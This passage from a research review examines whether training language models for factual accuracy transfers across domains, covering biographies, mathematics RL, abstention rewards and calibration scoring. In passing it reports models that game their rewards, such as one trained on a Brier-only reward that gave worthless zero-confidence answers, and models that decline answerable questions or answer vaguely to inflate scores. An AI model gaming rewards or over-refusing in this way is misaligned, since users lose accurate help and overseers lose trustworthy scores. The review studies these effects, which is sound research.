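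These figures are enough to calculate transfer ratios. With the probe filter, training on biographies raised Mistral's score on biographies from 29.6 to 76.6, a gain of 47.0 points. Training on plots raised the same score to 68.6, a gain of 39.0, and training on medical terms raised it to 56.8, a gain of 27.2.

from plots: 39.0 / 47.0 = 0.83

from medical terms: 27.2 / 47.0 = 0.58

Mistral's other ratios lie between 0.51 and 0.80, and Llama-2's between −0.08 and 0.69. Taken at face value, most of these ratios favour the general-skill hypothesis. A model trained only on film and book plots got more than four fifths of the benefit of training on biographies.

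### How much of the transfer is brevity?

After training on plots, Mistral wrote much less about people. It declined to write 45% of the biographies, up from 1%, and those it wrote shrank from an average of 63 claims to about 14. Multiplying the average number of claims by the average share supported gives a rough count of supported claims, which fell from about 19 per biography to about 9, or to about 5 per request if refusals count as zero. False claims fell much further, from about 44 per biography to about 4. That reduction is useful, but readers would also learn less about the person.

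The random filter shortens the training text without making it more accurate, which helps separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of length. It still raised Mistral's score on biographies from 29.6% to 53.4%, half of the in-domain gain. That half must come from something other than more accurate training text, such as shorter answers or more refusals.

Newman and colleagues ran this control only within each domain. Interpreting the transfer ratio requires a control in which the model trains on randomly filtered plot summaries and then writes biographies. The truth of the summaries would explain less than four points of Mistral's 39-point gain if that model scored 65%, but nearly all of the gain if it scored 35%.

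Without that control, the best available substitute is to subtract the random-filter score in the target domain from both the numerator and denominator of the ratio. For Mistral on biographies after training on plots, this gives (68.6 − 53.4) / (76.6 − 53.4), or 0.66. The same calculation for every pairing, using the probe filter, gives these ratios.

| Tested on | Trained on | Mistral | Mistral, above random | Llama-2 | Llama-2, above random |
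|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Plots | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| | Medical | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Plots | Biographies | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| | Medical | 0.71 | 0.11 | −0.08 | −0.47 |
| Medical | Biographies | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| | Plots | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Every ratio falls, and most are now below a half, but the correction may go too far. The random filter kept as many claims as whichever other filter kept the fewest. Where that number was zero, the control text presumably became an apology too, so the control would also have taught the model to decline on the topics it knew least about.

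Llama-2's answers about medical terms are the strongest sign that something besides brevity carries over. After training on biographies, it never abstained and wrote about 28 claims per answer, twice as many as the model trained on randomly filtered medical text, yet it was more accurate (49.2% against 41.2%). Brevity probably helped, since Llama-2 wrote 68 claims per answer before training, but it can't explain why Llama-2 was more accurate than a model that wrote shorter answers.

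After training on biographies, Mistral's score on plots rose from 13.6% to 59.7%, while its answers stayed at ten claims and it hardly ever abstained. Its starting score was suspiciously low, since Llama-2 started at 47.4% on the same titles and Gemma-7B, a third model, at 28.7%. Even the random filter raised Mistral's score to 52.1%, so the model may have been answering the request in some odd way that almost any fine-tuning would correct.

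Shorter answers don't always score higher, either. After training on medical terms, Llama-2 wrote plot summaries with 8 or 9 claims instead of 21 and abstained more often, yet its score fell to 46.4% with the probe filter and 38.2% with the document filter. Only the second drop is larger than the noise. Newman and colleagues avoid strong claims about which domain transfers best because the medical training set was the smallest and they didn't equalize the length of the training texts across domains.

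Some of the improvement also comes from vagueness. When the two filters disagreed about a claim, the probe tended to keep the shorter and less specific one. For example, it kept the claim that George Washington's mother remarried, while only the document filter kept the claim that the Department of State dates from his presidency. One biography that Mistral wrote after training contains only true claims, but it reads, in full, "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work." Two people rated 100 such biographies for detail, and both found 37 of them solidly informative.

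Another weakness is that MiniCheck was used to filter the documents, label the probes' training data and grade the final tests. A model that learned to write claims MiniCheck accepts would score higher in every domain, whether or not the claims were true. MiniCheck's labels matched human labels on 83% of about 3,000 biography claims, almost as often as GPT-4o's did, so the scores could be somewhat inflated in this way.

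Refusals can also inflate accuracy scores on short answers. When Newman and colleagues applied the method to TriviaQA, Llama-2's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 60% to 65%, but it now declined to answer 61% of the questions, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 60% to about 25%.

### Preference training that leaves length alone

In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) found much less transfer. Following Tian and colleagues, they scored biographies of famous people and trained two Llama models on about 2,750 pairs, trying five preference methods, including DPO. They then gave the trained models four tests. The first asked for more biographies, and the second for open-ended explanations of many topics, such as a Brazilian drug company. The third contained questions with false premises, which the model should notice and correct.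 The fourth asked short questions, such as which languages the actor Mila Kunis spoke as a child.

The table gives each model's score before training and the range of scores after the five kinds of training. The first two rows are percentages of supported claims, and the others are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Test | Llama-2-7B before | After | Llama-3-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
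| Biographies | 82.1 | 82.9–89.2 | 86.4 | 82.8–91.9 |
| Open-ended explanations | 60.4 | 61.3–64.3 | 69.1 | 68.1–72.3 |
| False premises | 23.0 | 34.5–44.0 | 82.9 | 47.3–85.8 |
| Short questions | 68.1 | 60.9–67.4 | 74.3 | 56.2–74.0 |

On open-ended explanations, which are closest in form to the biographies, the models never gained more than about four points. All ten trained models did worse on short questions than they had before training. Of the two base models, Llama-2 improved on false premises with every method, while Llama-3 lost at least 17 points with four of the five.

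Newman and colleagues tested the same Llama-2 chat model and saw gains of 16 points on medical terms after training on biographies. Changes in answer length probably explain much of the contrast with Yuan and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy rose by 2 points. DPO left Llama-2's explanations at about 30 claims in that experiment, but the answers in Newman and colleagues' lost more than half their claims. The starting points differed too. A model that writes 78 claims about a little-known person, most of them unsupported, can improve a lot by stopping sooner, while one that already gets 82% of its claims about celebrities right has fewer wrong claims to cut.

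Yuan and colleagues blame "under-alignment", meaning that the training changed the model too little outside biographies. For each token the trained Llama-2 wrote, they checked whether the original model would have ranked it lower. Such changes were about a third as common in the open-ended explanations as in biographies. Under-alignment plausibly explains the small gains on explanations, but it doesn't fit Llama-3's results on false premises, where DPO cut accuracy from 83% to 56%, because a drop that large requires a considerable change in the model's behaviour.

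Training on long biographies made answers to short questions worse, even though many of those questions are about famous people and the subject had therefore hardly changed. The obstacle here was the change in the form of the answer rather than the change in subject.

As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues added training pairs about single facts. They took individual claims from the biographies, asked the model many times whether each was true, and kept the claims on which its answers conflicted. They then paired the right verdicts with the wrong ones. With these pairs added to DPO, Llama-3 scored 67% instead of 56% on false premises and 77% instead of 70% on short questions, but lost about three points on open-ended explanations. Adding ordinary trivia questions about celebrities instead helped just as much on short questions (78%) but lowered the score on false premises to 50%. Training in one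 form mostly helped with that form, much as in Jang and colleagues' experiment with made-up capitals.

### Training on short questions from many subjects

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization*, studied whether training on short factual questions makes a model more accurate on other tasks. They built FactualBench, a set of about 181,000 Chinese questions, by having GPT-4 write questions and answers from entries in the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike. The questions cover 21 domains, including medicine, law, farming, military history and internet slang.

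Their training method, PKUE, samples eight answers to each question, marks them against the answer key, and uses DPO to make the model prefer its correct answers to its wrong ones. They trained two models this way on 24,000 of the questions, and also retrained both with Tian and colleagues' method for comparison.

The tests differ from the training questions mainly in form. TruthfulQA (in English) and HalluQA (in Chinese) contain questions designed to draw out false answers, CMMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and in HaluEval the model judges whether a given text contains a hallucination. The table gives the percentage correct.

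| Test | Qwen2-7B before | Tian's method | PKUE | Baichuan1 before | Tian's method | PKUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactualBench | 56.3 | 56.2 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 52.8 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 30.2 | 32.0 | 33.8 |
| HalluQA | 46.4 | 50.4 | 49.8 | 32.0 | 30.9 | 38.4 |
| CMMLU | 80.9 | 80.1 | 82.2 | 48.9 | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| HaluEval | 52.3 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.4 | 50.9 | 50.6 |

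PKUE improved every score, though many of the gains were only a point or two. For Qwen2, Tian and colleagues' method did about as well as PKUE on the two sets of misleading questions and worse on the rest. It didn't raise Qwen2's score on FactualBench, which agrees with Yuan and colleagues' finding that training on long answers does little to make short ones more accurate. PKUE has an advantage on FactualBench because its training questions came from the same collection.

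PKUE's gains on FactualBench look like the better recall that Yang and colleagues found in trivia. After training, Qwen2 was right 55% of the time on questions it had previously answered correctly in four of eight attempts, but only 3.4% of the time on those it had failed all eight times. Abstention can't explain the gains, because the judge counted "I don't know" as wrong and only about 1% of answers were evasive to begin with.

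Siyuan Zhang and colleagues think long answers make poor training material because their scores mix accuracy with length, and because a preferred answer can contain errors. Suppose one biography has eight true claims and two false ones, and another has seven true and three false. DPO raises the probability of the first biography, including its two errors, and lowers the probability of the second, including its seven true claims. A pair of short answers usually differs in a single fact, so the model gets a clearer signal about which fact was wrong. Yuan and colleagues make nearly the same argument for their single-fact pairs.

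Lin and colleagues offer some evidence that breadth may matter as much as length. Before training Llama-2-70B on a wide mixture of requests, they had a model identify those that needed facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee but not one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For the factual requests, they used the model's own writing as demonstrations and added preference pairs based on claim-level scores. Compared with ordinary training on the same mixture, accuracy rose from 42% to 48% on biographies, from 42% to 49% on varied factual requests and from 53% to 59% on a second varied set. The number of correct claims also rose slightly on all three tests, so the gains didn't come from saying less.

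Training on long answers can therefore improve long answers on many topics, at least when the training requests are also varied. This is limited evidence of transfer between domains, because neither *FLAME* nor PKUE's main experiments kept a domain out of training. Every domain in the FactualBench test also supplied training questions, from 54,489 on film and entertainment down to 310 on high technology. Siyuan Zhang and colleagues also dropped every encyclopedia entry with fewer than half a million views, so obscure subjects, such as minor battles and forgotten novels, are probably missing from both the training and the test. They could measure transfer with their existing data by training one model on every domain and another on all but one, then comparing the two models' accuracy on the omitted domain.

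## Does training on mathematics make a model more accurate about other subjects?

Training on mathematics could help a model reason better in other subjects, for example by ruling out a diagnosis that doesn't fit the symptoms. It could also lead the model to make fewer false statements of fact. These two effects are easy to confuse, but better reasoning corrects a factual error only when the model can work out the right answer from other facts that it recalls correctly. Most studies of transfer from mathematics have measured reasoning.

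### Reasoning outside mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used 47,000 mathematics problems to train Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had only been pretrained. They trained one version with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers. They trained another to imitate long solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions that reached the right answer. The table gives the percentage correct on ten of their twelve tests.

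| Test | Before | Supervised | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
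| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting hallucinations) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised every score, while supervised training lowered six of the eight scores outside mathematics. But few of these tests depend on recalling facts. CoQA supplies the passage that contains the answer, and IFEval checks details such as whether a title has the requested brackets. HeadQA comes closest to testing factual knowledge, and reinforcement learning raised that score by 2.6 points.

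Some of the larger changes probably reflect the form of the answers. A model that guessed on HaluEval's yes-or-no questions should get about half right, so the supervised model's score of 2.3% suggests that it rarely gave an answer the scoring program could read. When Huan and colleagues asked it for a resignation email, it wrote thousands of repetitive tokens about how to interpret the request and never produced the email. The original model's 10.7% on ACPBench is also suspiciously low for a multiple-choice test.

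Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 published models with the models they were trained from. They divided each model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics. On tests that need little reasoning, this index was negative for all nine models trained with supervision and positive for five of the six trained with reinforcement learning. But relative gains exaggerate small changes when the starting score is low. One 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 104.5%, apparently perfect transfer, because it rose from 0.3% to 1.3% on CoQA and from 1.1% to 2.1% on HaluEval, though it got slightly worse on the other two tests. In the controlled experiment, CoQA alone accounts for almost nine tenths of the index.

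The evidence that the training methods differ is more convincing. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserves other skills better than imitation does, though it improves them little. The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the difference to on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own samples, and reports that supervised training can transfer too if it is on-policy. Similarly, in the trivia experiments, repeated fine-tuning on a model's own fresh correct answers nearly matched GRPO.

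### Law, medicine and finance

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They used 16 tests to compare 18 published models with the models they started from. The models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 on tests of medicine, law, finance and checking statements against tables.

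They then trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, in three separate runs. Each run used 40,000 questions from mathematics, code or a mixture of other subjects ("knowledge" in the table). They repeated the mathematics run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage correct on the five tests outside mathematics and code.

| Test | Qwen before | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge | Llama before | Mathematics |
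|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 | 46.7 | 51.8 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.1 | 53.5 |
| TabFact (statements about tables) | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 55.3 | 66.2 |
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 | 58.7 | 58.5 |
| FinBench (financial problems) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 | 28.5 | 30.0 |

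For Qwen, training on mathematics lowered the unweighted average of these tests by 1.4 points, and FinBench accounts for all of the drop. But training on the knowledge questions also lowered four of the five scores, even though the model's rewards on those questions rose substantially during training. Because training on similar material produced no gain, the transfer ratio has no usable denominator. The result may reflect the model and the tests as much as the effect of mathematics. Hu and colleagues had also removed questions that only required recalling a fact, so the knowledge run differed from the factuality training used for trivia.

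In the other direction, training on the knowledge questions raised Qwen's average over four mathematics tests by 1.7 points, compared with 2.9 from training on mathematics, a ratio of about 0.6. Both gains are small enough for chance to matter.

Llama's score on MedQA, by contrast, rose from about the level of random guessing to 53.5%. Mathematics problems can't have taught it that much medicine, so before this training it must have known the material but failed to use it or to give its answers in a readable form. Hu and colleagues emphasize that Llama gained 6.5 points in mathematics and only 1.4 elsewhere. The second figure is an average weighted by test size, and it includes programming, where Llama lost 16.6 points on one test.

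Hu and colleagues attribute the limited transfer to differences in reasoning. Mathematics and code follow fixed logical steps, while a legal question may require interpreting a long document or weighing conflicting evidence. To measure this, they had GPT-4o label steps such as planning or checking in another model's solutions. The mix of steps in mathematics was closer to the mix in code (a difference of 0.18 on their scale) than to the mix in the knowledge tests (0.29). In the published version of the study, they write that gains "generalize inconsistently" and can vanish where the reasoning differs.

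The starting model seems to explain more of the disagreement with Huan and colleagues. Qwen3-14B-Base had not yet learned to act as an assistant, so training on mathematics could also teach it to finish a solution and state an answer clearly. Hu and colleagues deliberately chose starting models that could already follow instructions. Their main one had also learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, so it had less of this general skill left to gain. Lyu's finding about answer format and Llama's jump on MedQA both fit this explanation.

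### Which kinds of reasoning improve?

The choice of tests also matters. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) took 3,000 questions from each of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will do) and tables. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on each domain separately and on all 18,000 questions together, then ran 13 tests.

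Scores in mathematics, code and science rose after training in other domains. Scores in logic, simulation and tables rose mainly after training on questions from the same domain, though the larger model showed some transfer to tables. Scores also rose more on easy tests than on hard ones, even within mathematics. Cheng and colleagues tried to rule out answer format as the cause. They continued each training run until its scores levelled off, and they checked that the 32-billion-parameter model, which followed instructions better from the start, showed much the same pattern.

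Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining exposure explains the difference. Pretraining data includes a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning can draw out skills the model already has in those subjects, while unfamiliar puzzles require it to learn something new. This is plausible, but they inferred the exposure instead of measuring it. Exposure also doesn't explain Hu and colleagues' results, since medical and legal writing is common on the web. In history, a model can have a lot of exposure to the subject but little to a particular fact. For example, its training data may include thousands of accounts of battles but only two that name a particular commander.

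Later work supports the idea that mathematics scores are unusually easy to raise. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), Qwen3-4B improved in mathematics after training in any of four domains, while its logic and puzzle scores depended mainly on training data from those domains. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training on ordinary chat requests, scored by a reward model, improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics. Even Ma and Hewitt's trivia training raised a MATH score. A gain in mathematics after training on something else is therefore weak evidence of a general skill, and we can infer little from it about whether training on mathematics improves other subjects.

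Evidence on whether training on mathematics helps with other subjects is less consistent. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that mathematics transferred best of four domains and helped most with general reasoning. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised average puzzle scores from 9% to 24% but made coding worse, whereas Hu and colleagues found that it helped with code. The difficulty of the problems may partly explain such differences. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on harder mathematics problems instead of an unfiltered set, it scored 5.9 points higher on AIME 2024 but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, an easy programming test.

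The model trained on all six domains matched or beat the single-domain models on most tests, although it also saw six times as many questions. For open-ended requests, such as an essay on how critics received the novel, the type of reward may matter more than the mix of domains. *Where and What to Reward?* found that checking answers against a key soon stopped improving responses to such requests, whichever questions the model trained on, and that further gains required a reward model.

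### False statements after reasoning training

None of this shows that training on mathematics makes a model more truthful, and some evidence suggested the opposite. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared ordinary models with related reasoning models on TruthfulQA, HalluQA and HaluEval-QA, a part of HaluEval that asks which of two answers is correct. The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct answers for some of these models, with each reasoning model listed below an ordinary one.

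| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 | 36.7 | 12.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.8 | 14.6 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| o1 | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |

Scores fell most for the two "distilled" models, which learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's writing and had no reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues found similar damage from imitation. A score of 11.6% on a choice between two answers is far below chance, so many of these "hallucinations" may be unreadable answers. DeepSeek-R1 is better evidence because it went through large-scale reinforcement learning. It lost about 8 to 19 points. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did better than GPT-4o on all three tests.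 Li and Ng didn't present o1 and GPT-4o as a matched pair, but the comparison shows that reasoning models need not be less truthful.

The October 2026 review *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* also describes mixed results. Among 12 pairs of models, all four reasoning models that had supervised training before reinforcement learning improved on two sets of factual questions. The three that had only reinforcement learning got worse on TriviaQA. According to the review, the data, rewards and training methods all changed together, so these comparisons can't show which was responsible.

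*PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that don't exist and found that reasoning models made up more answers than ordinary ones. Longer reasoning is not a sufficient explanation either, because a larger reasoning budget didn't increase the rate of made-up answers, and GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one.

### Can rewards for final answers cause hallucination?

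Li and Ng blame rewards that depend only on the final answer. Part of their argument concerns noise. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p and gets a 1-or-0 reward. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, only correct samples change the model. The average update is then proportional to p, and its variance to p(1 − p), which gives

variance / (average update)² = (1 − p) / p

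The ratio is 1 when p is 0.5 and 99 when p is 0.01. On hard questions, the model therefore gets long stretches of no feedback, interrupted by an occasional large update. Li and Ng argue that the model has to vary its answers to find the rare correct ones, and that this randomness increases the risk of hallucination. They add that a model can get stuck if it always gives the same wrong answer, because it never earns a reward.

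These points explain why a model may fail to learn a correct answer. They explain less well why it would become less truthful, especially on subjects the training didn't cover. The last two points also describe opposite conditions, one with too much variety in the answers and the other with none. GRPO avoids part of the problem, since it makes wrong answers less likely whenever at least one answer in the group is right.

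They read 200 HaluEval-QA questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 had not, and traced most of the errors to false steps in the reasoning, which suggests a simpler mechanism. A reward for the final answer gives every step of a successful solution the same credit, including any false statement that didn't affect the answer. In mathematics, false steps usually lead to wrong answers and so tend to lose reward. On a multiple-choice history question, a model can more easily reach the right option through false reasoning, for example by relying on a treaty that never existed.

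Li and Ng tested a remedy by training models on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions with supporting Wikipedia passages. A checking model compared each sentence of the reasoning with the passages. Training then made supported sentences more likely and contradicted sentences less likely, whether or not the final answer was right. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA, and from 35.7% to 75.5% on MATH500. GRPO with only final-answer rewards did worse on the same mixture of questions. Reasoning training and truthfulness are therefore compatible, but the gains in truthfulness came from adding and checking factual material rather than from the mathematics.

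### From o3 to GPT-5

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini contains the best-known figures on this subject. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o1 answered 47% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 16%. Its successor, o3, answered 59% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 33%. The smaller o4-mini did worse than both, with 36% correct and a hallucination rate of 48%. OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall, and so made more true and more false ones. If both percentages are shares of all the questions, o1 gave neither a correct nor a false answer about 37% of the time, and o3 only about 8%. Much of the increase in hallucinations would then come from a greater willingness to guess. Rewards for mathematics can encourage guessing because they give no credit for declining to answer. Models can become less likely to decline during such training and regain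 this tendency with further training.

The increase didn't last. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, compared o4-mini with a small reasoning version of GPT-5 on SimpleQA. The share of wrong answers fell from 75% to 26%, mainly because the newer model declined to answer about half the questions, while o4-mini had declined almost none. The share of correct answers fell slightly, from 24% to 22%, so there is no sign that the newer model recalled more. Since OpenAI changed many parts of the training at once, neither system card can isolate the effect of mathematics.

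### How much of the evidence concerns the humanities?

Neither Huan and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested models on history or literature. The nearest test Hu and colleagues used was LegalBench. Cheng and colleagues used 1,000 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level exam that includes history and philosophy, but they classed it as science and gave one score for the whole set. Their 7-billion-parameter model trained on all six domains scored 31.8%, compared with 29.8% and 27.3% for two models trained mainly on mathematics. At 32 billion parameters, one of the mathematics models did best, scoring 46.1% compared with 43.6% for the model trained on all six domains.

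*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) used a broader test, with 138 questions on history, 120 on philosophy and 137 on law. Training on 8,000 MATH problems gave better results in mathematics than training on a single artificial question that combined several subjects, but the single question worked better on most of the other benchmarks. A large supply of mathematics problems doesn't seem to be essential for improving results outside mathematics.

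*Warm Up Before You Train* (2025) trained a model on 100 of the 381 history questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and tested it on the rest. The model improved as it learned to give very short answers, a habit that training on long mathematical solutions would not encourage.

Tests of this size can detect only large effects. When accuracy is near 50%, the margin of error is about ±8 percentage points with 138 questions and about ±6 with 281, so a gain like the 2.6 points on HeadQA would be too small to detect. Multiple-choice questions also list the correct answer among the options, so even a clear improvement on them would not show whether the model could name the commander unprompted.

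## Does learning to admit ignorance in one subject carry over to others?

To decline at the right times, a model must estimate fairly accurately how likely its answer is to be right, and decline when that chance is low. It could plausibly learn to do both in mathematics or trivia and then do the same in history. But the usual reward for correct answers teaches models to answer even when they are unlikely to be right.

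### Why a plain reward teaches guessing

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. If the model's best guess at the commander's name has probability p of being right, guessing earns p on average and declining earns 0, so guessing is the better policy even when p is one in a thousand.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs c points, the average reward for guessing is

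p − c(1 − p)

Declining still earns 0, so guessing pays only when

p > c / (1 + c)

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. If the penalty is 1 and the model has a 30% chance of getting the commander's name right, guessing would earn 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so the model would do better to decline.

Developers can get the same effect by giving partial credit for declining to answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes *TruthRL* (2025) as one of several methods that give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and something in between for an abstention. The confidence threshold for answering then equals the partial credit, so giving half a point for "I don't know" works like a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer.

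A confidence threshold for answering is only useful if the model accurately estimates its chance of being right. A model that learned in mathematics to answer only when it is at least 50% confident could apply the same rule in history and still make up the names of commanders, because it estimates an 80% chance of being right when the true chance is 5%.

### Unanswerable mathematics problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers, and tested them on questions that have no answer. All four models refused less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

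They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini made by removing a condition or making it vague. In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, starting from 1, and erases one of them. The solver has to find the erased number, given that the average of the rest is 35 7/17. Without the words "starting from 1", the problem has many solutions. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37, while one trained on the mixture answered "I don't know".

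The table gives percentages after ordinary training and after training on the mixture. The first three rows show how often each model declined unanswerable questions, and the rest show how often it solved answerable problems.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 79 |
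| Unanswerable competition problems | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 75 |
| Unanswerable factual questions | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 16 → 35 | 1 → 70 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 80 → 80 | 83 → 79 |
| MATH-500 | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 70 → 70 | 43 → 40 |
| OlympiadBench | 25 → 23 | 25 → 23 | 23 → 22 | 11 → 9 |
| Minerva (undergraduate level) | 24 → 22 | 23 → 19 | 17 → 17 | 17 → 19 |
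| AMC 2023 | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 15 → 12 |

The factual questions come from a collection called SelfAware and include "where are all aliens located?" Training raised the share of these questions that Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer from 1% to 94%, although none of the training problems resembled them. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge.

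That conclusion depends on how often the trained models would decline factual questions they could answer, which the experiments didn't test. All of the answerable questions were mathematics, apart from some physics in OlympiadBench. A model that said "I don't know" to everything except well-posed mathematics problems would score 100% on SelfAware but wouldn't answer any history questions. Two results make such a general reluctance to answer a real possibility. Qwen2.5-7B declined more of the factual questions than of the unanswerable competition problems, which were much closer to its training. The small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B hardly learned to decline unanswerable mathematics, but its refusals of factual questions still doubled. Questions about aliens may be easier to recognize as unanswerable, but a general reluctance to answer would produce the same pattern.

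Every question, in both training and testing, also ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Users rarely add such an instruction, and the model might admit ignorance less often without it.

Declining also earned 1 if the problem was unanswerable and 0 if it was answerable, regardless of whether the model could solve it. Declining therefore earns more reward on average when the problem is more likely to be defective than the model is to solve it. If a hard problem has a 10% chance of being defective and the model has a 3% chance of solving it, the model should decline. This may explain some of the accuracy lost on the competition problems. Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy more. At a 50% share, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

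Spotting defective questions is useful, but it doesn't help with the question about the battle, which has a right answer that the model may not have stored. Training teaches a model to detect such gaps only if the reward depends on whether the model's own answers are right.

### Rewarding honest confidence

One way to do this is to have the model state how confident it is and to reward it for stating the right figure. A user can then choose the threshold, which might be low for a pub quiz and high for a medical question. Damani and colleagues call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With a = 1 for a right answer and a = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

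reward = a − (q − a)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to grade probabilities. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q²

The slope of this expression with respect to q is 2p − 2q, which is zero when q = p, so the model gets the highest average score by stating its true chance of being right. If its guess at the commander has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% scores 0.09 on average, while stating 90% scores −0.27. Stating the true chance scores p² on average, which rises with p, so the model also does best to give its most probable answer.

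Each part of the reward is necessary. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, it learned to give worthless answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but never correct. Some other scoring rules can favor such answers even when correct answers earn a point. With a logarithmic rule, an answer given with an accurate 25% confidence earns about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. A model trained this way stopped making predictions in a toy prediction task, although the same reward did not cause this problem on ordinary questions.

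*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used a logarithmic reward but trained only the model's confidence ratings. The model answers a trivia question, and that answer is fixed before the model rates its confidence in it from 0 to 10. Only the rating earns a reward, so training does not reward the model for answering badly on purpose.

### Average calibration and telling right from wrong

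Good calibration can mean that a model's confidence is right on average or that it separates right answers from wrong ones, and the two don't always improve together. Expected calibration error measures the first. Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers, and average the gaps. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% for every answer has an error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust.

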